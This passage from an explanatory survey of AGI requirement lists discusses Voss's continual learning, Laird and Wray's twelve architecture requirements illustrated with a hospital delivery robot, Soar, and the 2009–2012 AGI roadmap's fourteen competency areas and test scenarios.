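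Another result avoids back-propagation. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes a model with 27 billion weights, the numbers in which a network stores what it has learned. Given access to its weights and its graded answers, the model diagnosed a failure, edited the weights responsible and became 6.6 percentage points more accurate on problems it had never seen. This self-adjustment is more drastic than any Voss asked for in 2002. However, it is a repair made after a graded test, and smaller models in one family either made no edit or made edits that damaged them.

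Other systems don't change their weights and keep what they learn in the conversation or in stored notes. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent built on the model Mistral Large succeeded at 6.4% of a set of hard tasks without a memory, 10.3% with a memory of its own experience and 17.0% with stored instructions. Voss does not accept such methods, because they never update the core model systematically or permanently. This makes lasting learning a requirement about architecture. If it is treated as a competency instead, an agent that checks its notes and then does the job properly has learned the job. Voss's own test for AGI measures competency. The system is placed in a call centre, where it reads the manuals and listens to some calls, and it must then take calls and tell when to ask a supervisor. To rule out a system with fixed weights, he would have to show that it couldn't pass.

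Current models do very well at learning within a single session. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark puts a system in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so it has to work out both the rules and the goal. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% when the set-up preserved its reasoning between requests, which suggests that performance depends heavily on what the system can remember. The model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

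In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) tested somewhat older models and found much weaker learning over a long series of jobs. In one of the six domains, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with cryptic labels. Learning the labelling conventions lets it answer later questions with fewer queries. Halfway through, the database changes and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. The researchers compared each system's scores with and without access to its earlier experience, and expressed the improvement as a share of the largest possible. A system that scored 40 out of 100 without its experience and 55 with it would have gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in view, achieved 25.4% overall and beat every system with a purpose-built memory. Agents often stuck to a mistaken early belief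 even after feedback showed it was wrong.

Voss's requirement may also cover several abilities that don't go together. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares ways of keeping a model up to date. Prompt-based methods adapted quickly to each new stage but did worse on later tasks. Distillation, which trains a model to reproduce another model's outputs, built up knowledge steadily but had trouble replacing outdated facts. Reinforcement learning during use, which Voss says rules out incremental learning, coped best with changed facts but was sensitive to errors in the reward. Voss's 2023 list separates learning new things from unlearning old ones, but the latest three essentials, which are incremental learning, abstract concepts and metacognition, combine them again.

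## Laird and Wray's twelve architecture requirements, 2010

In *Cognitive Architecture Requirements for Achieving AGI*, Laird and Wray described an intelligent agent's environment, the tasks it meets there and the agent's own situation, then derived what its architecture must provide. Voss, by contrast, began with one ability, learning, and worked out what a machine would need in order to have it. Laird was one of Soar's developers, and Robert Wray had built agents with it.

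They thought this might be more productive than comparing the features of architectures directly. If one architecture has a separate memory for past experiences and another doesn't, a comparison of features shows only that they differ. To decide which design is better, researchers need to know what an agent will have to remember, and why.

### The eight characteristics

The description has eight parts, C1 to C8. The table paraphrases the version that Adams and colleagues reprinted in 2012 and applies each part to a robot that delivers meals and medicines in a hospital.

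| | Characteristic | For a hospital delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | The environment is complex, with many kinds of structured objects that affect one another | A trolley has drawers with medicines in them, and it blocks the bed behind it |
| C2 | The environment changes by itself, and new kinds of things turn up in it | People walk past, and one day a door has a new type of lock |
| C3 | Patterns that matter for the task exist at several time scales | Lift doors close after seconds, lunch comes daily, and flu comes in winter |
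| C4 | Other agents affect how well the agent does | A nurse takes the lift first |
| C5 | Tasks can be complex, varied and new | A doctor asks the robot to guide a visitor, which it has never done |
| C6 | Agent, environment and tasks interact in complex but limited ways | The robot sees one corridor at a time and can carry only a few trays |
| C7 | The agent has limited computing resources | It can't check every possible route before it moves |
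| C8 | The agent exists continually for a long time | It works for years among the same staff |

Chess has few of these characteristics. The opponent's moves matter (C4) and no computer can search the whole game (C7), but no new kind of piece appears and a program can start afresh with every game. Adams and colleagues expected the characteristics to exclude most narrow AI at the outset.

They also made two of them stricter, adding to C1 that objects have an internal structure and to C2 that the environment is open, meaning that the agent can't rely on a fixed library of objects, relations and events. A warehouse where the same twenty types of box arrive in an unpredictable order is dynamic but not open, so it would satisfy only the original C2.

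### The twelve requirements

The requirements run from R0 to R11. The table gives R0 in its 2010 form.

| | What the architecture must do |
|---|---|
| R0 | Keep a fixed structure for all tasks |
| R1 | Realize a symbol system |
| R2 | Represent and use knowledge in forms specific to one sense, such as images |
| R3 | Represent and use large bodies of varied knowledge |
| R4 | Represent and use both general knowledge and knowledge specific to one task |
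| R5 | Cope with knowing a great deal about a task, or very little |
| R6 | Represent and use beliefs that don't depend on what the agent currently perceives |
| R7 | Represent and use rich knowledge of how to act, organised in a hierarchy of tasks and subtasks |
| R8 | Represent and use knowledge about the agent's own knowledge and thinking |
| R9 | Support deliberation that is brief, open-ended or anything in between |
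| R10 | Support learning of many kinds, covering everything the agent needs to learn |
| R11 | Support learning bit by bit, while the agent operates |

R2 to R8 all require an architecture to use knowledge "effectively". An agent that stores ten million facts but takes an hour to find the relevant one would not satisfy R3.

Adams and colleagues replaced R0 with a requirement that the agent take on new tasks without anyone reprogramming it. They wanted to allow for a system that grows and perhaps changes its structure dramatically, provided that the agent makes the changes itself. A system that reorganised its own memory to suit a new kind of work would break the 2010 rule but satisfy the 2012 one. The later version seems better, since children's brains change a good deal as they grow up and nobody thinks this makes them less intelligent. The original R0 is also close to a tautology, because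 a cognitive architecture is fixed by definition.

### From the world to the design

The strength of the case for each requirement depends on the steps that derive it from the characteristics. The argument for R9, on deliberation, might start from the facts that the hospital changes while the robot is thinking (C2) and that the robot's computing speed is limited (C7). If the robot has twelve deliveries to make, there are about 479 million possible orders, and checking them all for the best one would take eight minutes at a million a second. If somebody pushes a bed into its path during the second minute, it has to stop at once, which it can't do if it must finish thinking before it acts. But some tasks are complex and new (C5), and a robot that always decided within a second would plan its round badly even when it had eight minutes to spare. The architecture therefore has to support both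 quick and lengthy deliberation. The argument depends on C7, because a machine with unlimited computing power could finish any deliberation in time.

Laird explains how Soar does this. Rules propose actions and express preferences among them. If the preferences select one action, the agent takes it after one decision cycle, which lasts about 50 milliseconds or less. If they leave a tie, or if no rule proposes anything, Soar registers an impasse and opens a "substate" in which the agent can search its memories, simulate what would happen or ask a person. Once the agent has an answer, a mechanism called chunking turns the reasoning into a new rule, so that next time the agent can decide without an impasse. Soar uses the same procedure for quick and slow decisions, but the argument from C2, C5 and C7 doesn't require this. A robot with an emergency brake and a separate planning program would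 also satisfy R9, if the two worked well together.

R6, on beliefs that don't depend on current perception, is easier to derive. An agent can sense only part of its environment at any moment (C6), but its task often depends on the other parts (C1, C5). In one of Laird's examples, a robot arm moves in front of a red object and hides it from the camera. Because the Soar agent has the knowledge that objects persist, it keeps the hidden one in its working memory and can still plan with it. It could instead move the arm and look again, like Spurrett's Tetris players, who turn the block on the screen. That works when looking is easy, but a robot that has to fetch a wheelchair from three floors away needs some belief about where wheelchairs are before it can go and look.

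The derivation of R11, on incremental online learning, is weaker. Because tasks can be new and the environment is open, designers can't supply all the necessary knowledge in advance. Because patterns recur (C3) and the agent exists for a long time (C8), what it learns now will be useful later. So it should learn, and if it is always working, it has to learn while it works. Limited computing power means it should also learn in small steps. Suppose it has 1,000 useful experiences a day. If it reprocessed all its past experiences after each new one, it would process about 67 billion items in its first year, compared with 365,000 if it processed each experience once.

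Continual existence doesn't by itself require learning at work. Engineers could retrain the robot every night, or train a copy of it while the original did its rounds and swap the two in the morning. Such a robot would exist continually in any ordinary sense and still not learn online. But overnight training is too slow for some news. If a nurse tells the robot at nine that a ward has closed, it needs to know this at five past nine. A stored note would be enough for that, though Voss and people who think agents with notes can learn a job disagree about whether storing a note counts as learning. The characteristics support quick retention of some facts and slower learning of the rest, which is a little less than R11 seems to require.

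### Does an agent need a symbol system?

R1 is the most contentious item on the list. The best argument for it is based on the variety of tasks. Suppose a nurse tells a robot to put the cup on the table unless there is a tray on the chair. With 50 kinds of object and 20 relations such as "on" and "behind", there are 50,000 simple statements of this sort, and 2.5 billion ways to join two of them with "unless". An agent with limited resources can't store a response to each, so it has to build its representation of the instruction out of reusable parts.

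This is a good argument for representations that an agent can combine freely, but symbol structures are only one proposal for how to get them. Laird favors symbols because they can be combined, leave out perceptual detail, make reasoning more efficient, more general and easier to inspect, and help agents communicate. These advantages don't show that symbols are necessary. R1 is also a requirement about structure, and Laird remarks that such requirements seem less fundamental than requirements about function, because they constrain how an architecture is realized and not what it does.

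The rest of the case for R1 seems to come from Laird and Wray's research tradition, since Soar grew out of Newell and Simon's symbol system hypothesis. A connectionist could accept all eight characteristics and reject R1 without contradiction. Anderson and Lebiere had already replaced Newell's symbol criterion with the ability to combine different pieces of knowledge, which is about all that the eight characteristics support.

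The list also omits attention, a way of selecting what to process, although C1 and C7 together suggest that an agent needs it. A complex environment provides far more information than an agent with limited computing can process. Scheibl, Richter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a cognitive architecture to enable natural language interaction*, combined Laird's requirements with two other sources to list what a robot needs to learn tasks in conversation with a human teacher, and they included attention. They point out that a powerful enough robot might record everything it sensed but still couldn't learn from the recording, because so little of it would be useful. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) lists 23 constraints on AGI, including ones for selective attention, curiosity and causal reasoning.

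Laird and Wray could answer that an agent that uses its knowledge effectively must already attend to the right things. This may be true, but someone could say the same about many abilities that do have their own line in the table, such as metacognition.

Scheibl and colleagues give separate support for two of the twelve requirements. A robot pupil has to know what it doesn't know, or it can't tell when to ask (R8). It also has to learn during the lesson, not just by reviewing the conversation afterwards, because each side adjusts to what the other has just understood (R11). This is a better argument for R11 than the one from continual existence, because overnight training would not be enough.

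### Necessary for what?

Laird and Wray write that the requirements are "hypothesized as necessary ones for human-level intelligence" and that the list is "not yet sufficient" to guarantee it. They also write that designs which meet the requirements should support human-level behaviour across a wide range of tasks. The last two claims are compatible if "support" means something like "make possible", since an architecture with no knowledge in its memories does very little.

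The claim that the twelve requirements are necessary depends on the eight characteristics. If every derivation worked, it would show that an agent needs the twelve features to do well over a long time in a world like ours. They would be necessary for any AGI only if every AGI had to be able to cope with that kind of existence. Nobody is likely to dispute that an AGI must cope with limited computing, since every physical machine has that limit, but it is more doubtful that an AGI must cope with a long existence. Many people would call a system generally intelligent if it ran for one afternoon, did any afternoon's work that a person could do, and was then erased, although it never needed to learn anything lasting.

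*Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) also presents its requirements as necessary but not sufficient, and it calls for a system to meet all of them at once. Specialised systems can meet such requirements one at a time, so an evaluator who gave credit for each one separately might mistake a narrow system for a general one.

Laird and Wray recognised a similar difficulty. In a passage that Adams and colleagues quote, they recommend building agents to test whether the requirements are necessary and sufficient, and they identify two challenges. The first is to find tasks and environments in which all the characteristics are active, so that an agent faces every requirement. Soar's own agents illustrate how hard this is, since each tests only some of the requirements. TacAir-Soar, a system of more than 8,000 rules, flew simulated military aircraft in training exercises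 in the 1990s. This required fast reactions and teamwork but little learning of new kinds of task. Rosie, a later Soar agent, has learned more than 60 games and puzzles from spoken or written instruction, but solitaire, for example, involves little time pressure. The 2009 roadmap workshop took up this first challenge.

The second challenge is that an architecture may meet some requirements but be impossible to extend to the others without losing the ones it already meets. For example, adding incremental learning (R11) to a neural network with a large body of knowledge (R3) may damage that knowledge, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Large memories can also slow decisions, because there is more to search. But Laird reports that Soar's memories for skills, facts and experiences have each held millions of items while its agents still reacted in real time. Even so, an architecture that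 meets nine of the twelve requirements isn't necessarily three-quarters of the way to meeting them all, because its developers may have to start again to get the last three.

### How Soar measures up

Laird rated Soar in 2022, though not directly against R0 to R11. He used nine of the constraints from Newell's 1990 book, leaving out those that apply mainly to living things, and added six capabilities of his own. He writes that there are 16 items, but he rates 15. In his ratings, "yes" means Soar agents have the capability to a significant extent, "partial" means some agents have shown aspects of it, and "no" means none has.

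| Laird's rating | Capabilities |
|---|---|
| Yes | Flexible behaviour; goal-directed behaviour; real-time operation; rich environments; symbols; representations specific to one sense; varied types and levels of knowledge; reasoning about past and future |
| Partial | Language; learning; autonomy within a social community; metacognition; emotion |
| No | Sense of self; core and commonsense knowledge |

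Most of the requirements about representing knowledge, R1 to R7, correspond to capabilities that Laird rated "yes". R8 corresponds to metacognition, and R10 and R11 to learning, all of which he rated "partial". Newell had given Soar a "yes" on learning in 1990. Soar agents can compile their reasoning into rules, store experiences and learn from rewards, but they can't learn a new task unless their developers have supplied a good deal of knowledge. Soar also has no built-in way to form new perceptual categories.

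Laird's team has never given Soar a large stock of everyday knowledge, so he doesn't know whether its agents lack common sense for that reason or because the architecture couldn't represent, retrieve or learn such knowledge properly. More generally, it is hard to test whether an architecture meets a requirement, because developers can blame an agent's failure on either the architecture or the knowledge they put into it.

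Laird gave Soar eight "yes" ratings out of 15, but he writes that after 40 years of work with it, essential elements still seem to him to be missing. He has two ideas about what is wrong. One is that his ratings mostly record whether a capability exists, and a few examples of a capability don't show that it is broad enough for everything a general agent might meet. He says a stricter judge might change many of the "yes" ratings to "partial".

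He also suggests that Soar can't "bootstrap" itself, meaning start with the architecture and some innate knowledge and become capable across a wide range of tasks. Rosie can learn a task from a single teaching session, but without close guidance it makes little progress and can't form new abstract concepts. Bootstrapping isn't one of the twelve requirements. It depends on how learning, existing knowledge and metacognition work together, so it is easy to miss when they are listed separately.

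### The Common Model of Cognition

Laird later took part in another attempt to specify what an architecture needs, based on what existing architectures have in common. Similarities among Soar, ACT-R and Rosenbloom's newer architecture, Sigma, led Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom to publish a "standard model of the mind" in 2017. It is now called the Common Model of Cognition, and Interalia Magazine's *Cross-pollination among neuroscience, psychology and AI research* calls it a community-wide effort. The model is an abstract specification of an architecture for a human-like mind, with perception, motor control, a working memory, and separate long-term memories for skills and for facts.

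When separate teams settle on similar designs, that is some evidence that the designs are good. But Laird and Rosenbloom built Soar together under Newell, and Lebiere developed ACT-R at Newell's old university, so their agreement may partly reflect what they all learned there. Evidence from outside this tradition would be stronger. Soar's *Publications* includes a 2021 paper in which Andrea Stocco and colleagues report that data on the connections between regions of the human brain support the model. This helps to show that people have such an architecture, but it doesn't settle whether a machine needs one.

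The Common Model of Cognition initially required less than Laird and Wray's list did. In 2010 they hypothesized that metacognition was necessary (R8), but Laird, Lebiere, Rosenbloom and Stocco only proposed adding it to the model in 2025, in *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition*. The same four have a further paper on the subject in press for the 2026 AGI conference.

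One difficulty with R8 is that architectures provide metacognition in different ways. Soar uses the same machinery to reason about a task and about its own reasoning, while MIDCA and Clarion have separate modules for metacognition. R8 allows either design. It also covers several abilities, and an agent can have some without the others. Laird reports that Soar agents are well equipped to reason about their actions, such as working out what they would do in some situation, but need extra knowledge to reason about what they know. A hospital robot could be good at predicting its own route but bad at noticing that it doesn't know where the pharmacy is.

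### Requirements from a single job

Bieger and Thórisson (2018), in *Requirements for General Intelligence*, thought that most lists of this kind, including Laird and Wray's, rested on researchers' intuitions. They started instead from a real job, air traffic control. People can learn this job, so an AGI able to learn anything a person can should be able to learn it too, and must therefore meet the job's requirements. They examined the control of arriving aircraft and derived 19 requirements in four groups.

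The first group covers learning from examples, from rewards, from teaching, and without any feedback. The second covers what they call cumulative learning, in which a system keeps learning for as long as it operates, builds new knowledge on old and needs few examples. The third is flexibility. For example, the number of aircraft in range keeps changing, so the system can't depend on inputs of a fixed size. If a directive changes the minimum distance between aircraft, staff should be able to tell the system and have it adapt almost at once. The system also has to estimate its own limits and alert a human when its confidence is low. The fourth group is understandability.

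The advantage of this method is that anyone who doubts an item can check it against the job. It supports online learning and awareness of one's own limits, which are close to R11 and R8, without relying on Laird and Wray's reasoning. Bieger and Thórisson don't require a symbol system. The closest item on their list is legibility, which means that a system expresses what it has learned in a form people can easily read, such as rules or program code, so that they can trust it.

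But the argument from the job to AGI only works for properties that anyone doing the job must have. Bieger and Thórisson also wanted their system to be modular, so that its users could turn off individual skills, and they wanted its functions to be small enough to verify automatically. Human controllers do the job without either property. Nobody can turn off only a controller's ability to sequence arrivals, or read the controller's rules as code. Controllers earn trust through certification, retraining and the colleagues who watch them work. Modularity, legibility and verifiability are sensible requirements for a control tower product, but an AGI could lack all three.

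Bieger and Thórisson then used the list to grade several approaches to AI from their designs alone. They concluded that neural networks failed almost every requirement. They found that Pei Wang's reasoning system, NARS, met or could be adapted to meet them all, and that AERA, an architecture Thórisson had helped develop, did about as well. They admitted that both were highly complex, and guessed that a graduate student would need about a year to get NARS ready for the project.

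Bieger and Thórisson's verdict on neural networks is out of date. They reasoned that such networks must go over large data sets many times, so online learning from a single example was "out of the question". That fairly described how engineers train a network's weights, but a large language model can now take a new rule from one sentence in a conversation and apply it straight away, with its weights unchanged. Bieger and Thórisson had looked for learning where they expected to find it, in the weights. Anyone who checks an architecture against a list runs this risk, because a system may provide a capability in a way the list's author didn't think of.

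### Language-model agents and unfamiliar events

The same caution applies to R0 to R11. Agents built on language models clearly satisfy some of these requirements. They take on new tasks without reprogramming, they have very large and varied knowledge, both general and specific, and many can think briefly or at length depending on the problem. Whether they meet R1 is unsettled, for the reasons that apply to all neural networks. The answer for R11 depends on whether notes and conversation histories count as learning.

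The answer also depends on what counts as the architecture. Scheibl and colleagues describe a robot that finds household items. It first searches its memory of past experiences in that home. If it finds nothing, it asks a language model where people usually keep such things. The language model supplies general knowledge (R3), while the robot's own memory supplies beliefs about things it can't see (R6) and grows as the robot works (R11). Neither part satisfies all three requirements, but the robot as a whole arguably does. Laird and Wray's requirements are for whole agents, so applying them to a language model alone is a bit like expecting one brain region to do what a whole person does. Researchers in the Soar group have also applied ideas from older architectures to agents that use language models, as in *Applying Cognitive Design Patterns to General LLM Agents* (Wray, Kirk and Laird, 2025).

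Wray and Laird have since written requirements for narrower situations. *Requirements for Recognition and Rapid Response to Unfamiliar Events Outside of Agent Design Scope*, which they published with Steven Jones in 2025, covers events that an agent's designers didn't provide for and that leave little time to think. Such events are an extreme case of the openness that Adams and colleagues had added to C2. Suppose water starts pouring through the ceiling in front of the hospital robot. The robot has to notice that its knowledge doesn't cover this (R8), and do so fast enough to keep the medicines dry (R9). It could pass a separate test of each requirement, recognising the limits of its knowledge when given a minute and braking promptly for beds, and still drive into the water.

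## The AGI roadmap workshop's fourteen competency areas, 2009 to 2012

Laird and Wray wanted tasks and environments that would make an agent face all their requirements at once. In October 2009, a group of researchers met at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville to look for some. Ben Goertzel and the university's Itamar Arel organised the meeting, and some of its ideas came from two earlier workshops on evaluating human-level AI that Laird had run with Pat Langley. Goertzel presented the results in a fifteen-minute slot at the AGI Conference in August 2011. The full article, by Adams and eleven colleagues, appeared in *AI Magazine* in March 2012. Its main list concerns what an observer can see a system do, whereas Laird and Wray's requirements concern an agent's design.

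### Why the group wanted a map

The participants didn't know how intelligence works, as one of them admitted in Foresight Institute's account of the meeting. They couldn't tell which parts of it are essential, or whether it depends on a few powerful principles or on "a huge kludge of random techniques". So they began by looking for tasks that a general intelligence could do but no hand-coded narrow program could.

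Adams and colleagues thought the greatest obstacle to progress was the lack of a common framework for working together and comparing results. There were nearly as many architectures as researchers, and almost every project that gave an AI a real or simulated body did so in a way nobody else could repeat. RoboCup, the robot football contest, was an exception because some of its leagues specify the robot and let teams change only the software. However, football is too narrow to test for AGI.

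A technology roadmap normally runs from a known starting point, through milestones, to an agreed destination. The group had no agreed starting point, since some researchers began with robots that learn to see and grasp, and others with logic and language. So they first mapped the terrain without choosing routes across it, and based the map on how children develop. The side of the map shows the four stages described by the psychologist Jean Piaget, from the infant who learns to reach and crawl to the adolescent who can reason about hypothetical events. The bottom shows three ideas from Lev Vygotsky, who stressed what children get from other people. Children first think out loud and later silently, they manage things with help that they can't yet do alone, and they inherit tools such as books and calculators.

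Piaget's stages follow one another, but the activities on the bottom axis can happen together. A child can think aloud, get help from a parent and use a picture book on the same afternoon, so it isn't clear what it would mean for a machine to be two-thirds of the way along that axis.

A roadmap based on stages of development also fits badly with the fixed structure that Laird and Wray's R0 requires. Adams and colleagues adopted the other requirements as a convenient starting point, but rewrote R0 to let a system restructure itself as it develops. If engineers had to add a module whenever the system reached a new stage, they would be responsible for its progress.

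The organisers had hoped to set out a more definite route to AGI. Gruetzemacher and Paradice report in *Toward Mapping the Paths to AGI* that the organisers had trouble getting participants to agree on a direction, because each argued for the roadmap that suited their own system. Goertzel later compared the result to a mountain with many paths to the top, where nobody at the bottom can easily tell which is easiest.

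### The fourteen areas

The group drew up a list of 14 competency areas, divided into 73 subareas, so that researchers could compare tasks set in different environments.

| Area | Number of subareas | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 7 | Vision, smell, touch, sensing one's own posture |
| Memory | 5 | Working memory, memory for events, memory for facts |
| Attention | 4 | Visual, auditory, social |
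| Social interaction | 6 | Appropriateness, cooperation, competition, relationships |
| Planning | 4 | Tactical, strategic, physical, social |
| Motivation | 4 | Creating subgoals, deferring gratification, altruism |
| Actuation | 4 | Physical skills, tool use, navigation |
| Reasoning | 6 | Induction, deduction, causal reasoning |
| Communication | 7 | Gestures, words, pictures, music |
| Learning | 5 | By imitation, from rewards, in dialogue, by experiment |
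| Emotion | 6 | Expressing emotion, controlling it, sympathy, empathy |
| Modelling self and others | 7 | Self-awareness, theory of mind, sympathy, empathy |
| Building and creation | 4 | Building with objects, forming new concepts, verbal invention |
| Quantitative skills | 4 | Counting, small-number arithmetic, measuring with simple tools |

The level of detail is uneven. Perception has seven subareas, including one for taste, while actuation has only four, and surgery, piano playing and swimming all fall under "physical skills". The map extends to adult thought, but its quantitative skills stop at small-number arithmetic and simple measurement, so a mathematician and a bright seven-year-old would score about the same on them.

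Some items also appear more than once. Sympathy and empathy appear under both emotion and modelling self and others, and relationships appear under both social interaction and modelling self and others. Communication is both its own area and an entry under social interaction. Some other words appear twice with different meanings. For example, "proprioceptive" perception is sensing where one's limbs are, while "proprioceptive" actuation is moving them into a given position.

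The areas are in no particular order. The group considered listing them in the order children acquire them, but decided against it because this would have favoured some research programmes. Developmental roboticists want to start with perception and movement, while researchers who start from logic prefer to leave both until later.

### From a competency to a test

A competency such as theory of mind is too general to test directly, so Adams and colleagues start by choosing a scenario, which consists of an environment, the tasks to do in it, and some assumptions about how the system interacts with it. Within the scenario, they pick a competency area, then a subarea, and write a task for that subarea. Each task also needs a scoring method.

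One of their examples, set in a virtual preschool, tests theory of mind, which falls under the competency area of modelling self and others. While Sam is in the room, Ben puts a red ball in a red box. Sam leaves, and Ben moves the ball to a blue box. When Sam comes back, Ben asks him where the ball is, and the tester asks the system where Sam thinks it is.

The right answer is the red box. A system that tracks only the ball will answer blue, because the ball is now in the blue box. To get the answer by understanding Sam, the system has to keep a separate record of what Sam has seen, and leave that record unchanged when the ball moves without him seeing it.

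A program could also get the answer by matching the red ball to the red box, without using any information about Sam. It could also pass by always naming the first box in the story. A tester can catch both shortcuts with a second version in which Sam stays in the room and watches, where the right answer is blue. Asking where the ball is now also helps, because a system that has lost track of the ball may fail for reasons unrelated to Sam.

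This is one reason to prefer families of tasks to single tasks, as Adams and colleagues do. Burnell and colleagues would add that testers should keep the tasks private, because a system that has already read the story and its answer may simply remember the answer.

Another example, for episodic memory, seems to contain a mistake. The tester asks a robot about times when it received an unusually large or small reward, and the robot should remember these significantly more accurately than events at random times. People's memories work roughly like this, but a robot that recorded everything perfectly would fail the test because it would remember both kinds of event equally well. A theory of the human mind such as ACT-R should include human limits of this kind, but there is no obvious reason to want them in an AGI.

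Two of the tasks for a coffee-making robot concern the same fact, that a drip pot works without its top and a percolator doesn't. Adams and colleagues classify this as physical reasoning if the robot works it out by simulating the pots, and as induction if it has noticed it in enough kitchens. An observer in the kitchen couldn't tell the difference, so a tester would have to inspect the robot's design or history to know which subarea to credit, although competencies are meant to be observable without such an inspection.

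### Six scenarios, or seven

Adams and colleagues speak of seven scenarios but describe only six under headings of their own.

In general video-game learning, the system receives a game's picture and sound, operates the controller, and must learn games its developers didn't know about in advance. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark is similar but simpler. In the preschool scenario, a robot or virtual child learns in a setting with blocks, balls and people to talk to. In the reading scenario, the system works through the primary-school reading curriculum, including the picture books. For story or scene comprehension, it might watch a cartoon and retell it in words, or turn a written story into a film sequence.

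The school scenario puts the system in a real high-school class, where it appears as an avatar on a big screen. Its assessment depends partly on how it approaches problems and gets on with the other students. The sixth scenario, the Wozniak test, is the coffee task under another name. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak had doubted that a robot would ever be able to make coffee in an unfamiliar house.

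Their map of the scenarios also includes the AI researcher Nils Nilsson's goal that machines should be able to do most of the tasks people do for pay. This may be the seventh scenario, though counting the robot and virtual preschools separately would also make seven.

"Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence" says that a scenario's tasks must together cover all the competency areas to be a reasonable test of AGI. The paper's own school scenario can't meet this condition, because it presents the classroom to the system as ready-made symbols. The system doesn't have to see, recognise speech or keep its balance, and hidden staff translate the classroom into symbols where software can't. This design was meant to let researchers work on higher abilities without waiting for better robots, which is sensible, but a perfect score would leave perception and actuation largely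 untested.

### The big switch statement

Adams and colleagues saw that somebody could pass a long list of tasks by writing a narrow program for each task and a simple harness that starts the right one, much as a switch statement sends each possible case to its own piece of code. One program would handle Sam and the ball and another would stack blocks, but neither would work in a kitchen.

They reply that many of the areas involve learning and generalisation. A programmer can't write the answer in advance when the task is to learn something new, so even a bundle of programs would need components that could learn a great deal. They also recommend using a few dozen closely related and fairly broad tasks, in a setting the developers don't know beforehand, such as an arbitrary preschool or textbook.

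This makes bundling harder but doesn't rule it out, which the authors didn't want to do because some people think human intelligence is much like a big switch statement. Testers could make bundling harder still by requiring combinations of abilities. The 73 subareas form 2,628 pairs, and a developer who needed a separate program for each pair might well find it easier to build something general. The coffee task requires such a combination. In Foresight Institute's account, its proposer concedes that engineers could hand-code most of the skills involved, but says it would be much cheaper to build a coffee machine into the robot.

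Adams and colleagues call the coffee task extremely difficult to cheat at, and MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) presents it as a possible operational definition of AGI. Goertzel, one of the paper's twelve authors, had sounded less sure in 2011. *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, which he wrote with Wigmore, put the task among tests that some researchers think capture the crux of AGI and others think narrow methods could probably pass. In the comments, Richard Loosemore proposed that making coffee should count only if the system had a record of learning its skills up to that point. Goertzel answered that somebody could program in all the skills at the start and have the system reveal them one by one.

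Burnell and colleagues don't object to a system made of modules, because the human brain has modules too. They would test the whole system, including any tools its developers built in. If they are right, a bundle of programs is a problem only when it fails at tasks nobody prepared it for.

### What would 50 per cent mean?

Adams and colleagues gave a rough guide to interpreting scores. If a system did well on tasks covering 25 per cent of the competency areas, in several scenarios, its creators could reasonably claim interesting progress. At 50 per cent they could claim very substantial progress, and at 90 per cent they could claim to be almost there.

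Covering 90 per cent of the fourteen areas means covering thirteen. A system could therefore come close to meeting the definition with no credit for learning, because learning and quantitative skills count equally.

The double entries also affect the score. Suppose a system must have every subarea to get credit for an area, and it can do everything except empathise. Because empathy appears under two areas, the system scores 12 out of 14, or 86 per cent. If empathy were listed only once, it would score 13, or 93 per cent.

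Counting subareas instead doesn't solve the problem. A system with 33 of the 73, not including sympathy or empathy, scores 45 per cent. If it then acquires both, it gains four entries, because each is listed twice, and its total of 37 is just over half. With the repeats removed, it would have 35 of 71, just under half. Counting subareas also gives perception nearly twice the weight of actuation, because the group listed more kinds of perception.

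Adams and colleagues would probably not be much troubled by this, since they call their guide a qualitative assessment and say the list offers no obvious way to measure progress precisely. Goertzel and Wigmore's objection is more serious, because it applies even to a list with no repeats. They suggest that general intelligence may depend on many components working together. In their simplified example, a system with all ten necessary components has human-level intelligence, one with eight is badly impaired, and one with six can hardly do anything. They also suppose that for any particular task, some much simpler narrow system will do better than the system with six components. A project that had built most of an AGI might then score close to zero, while a collection of narrow programs that was not leading to AGI might score 50 per cent.

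Goertzel and Wigmore admit that they haven't proved any of this. It would also be convenient for AGI developers with little to show, though Goertzel and Wigmore say they would love to have a good measure of partial progress. The history of language models seems to count against the strict version, because these models became useful for one kind of work after another while they still lacked abilities that most lists require, such as lasting learning on the job. Goertzel and Wigmore could reply that language models are the sort of simpler system they expected to do better on tests, but that reply would be harder to make about a system that does well on nearly every kind of test.

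The roadmap itself is an example of how little a percentage may mean. About ten years after the workshop, Gruetzemacher and Paradice wrote that some of AI's most impressive advances had been in video-game learning, reading and grade-school tasks, which made up more than half of the roadmap. They added that the amount of true progress in these domains was debatable.

### A list for finding gaps

Adams and colleagues think that probably neither their list nor Laird and Wray's is necessary or sufficient, although Laird and Wray had hypothesised that their own requirements were necessary. The competencies can't all be necessary, because they include smell, and people who lose their sense of smell are no less intelligent. Adams and colleagues do consider the creation of new concepts essential, but it is one of 73 entries, and nothing on the list distinguishes it from taste.

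The authors offer the list only as an intuitive guide, so its main use is to show what a set of tests leaves out. Someone who tests systems only in typed conversation can see from the list that their tests omit touch, navigation and tool use. They may decide that an AGI doesn't need these, as Voss did for his "Helen Hawking" design, but they will have made that decision openly, so others can dispute it.

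The article by Adams and colleagues has 150 citations in Scopus, an index of academic literature, according to the University at Buffalo's page for it. *A Review of 40 Years of Cognitive Architecture Research* (2016) used the list much as Adams and colleagues had intended, as a starting point for finding out which human abilities researchers had tried to model. The reviewers couldn't evaluate the areas directly, because each would need its own test scenarios, so they looked at which areas appeared in published practical applications. They found that only 7 of the 84 architectures they listed supported creative abilities.

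### Attempts to put the list on firmer ground

Adams and colleagues asked others to refine their list, and at the 2022 AGI conference one researcher tried to make it comprehensive. He collected well-established abilities from textbooks on psychology, neuroscience, AI and machine learning, and arranged 29 main ones in eight tables. The first table covers caring, including arousal and emotion, because he thinks people have to care about something before they truly understand it. He argued that full human intelligence needs all the abilities in some form.

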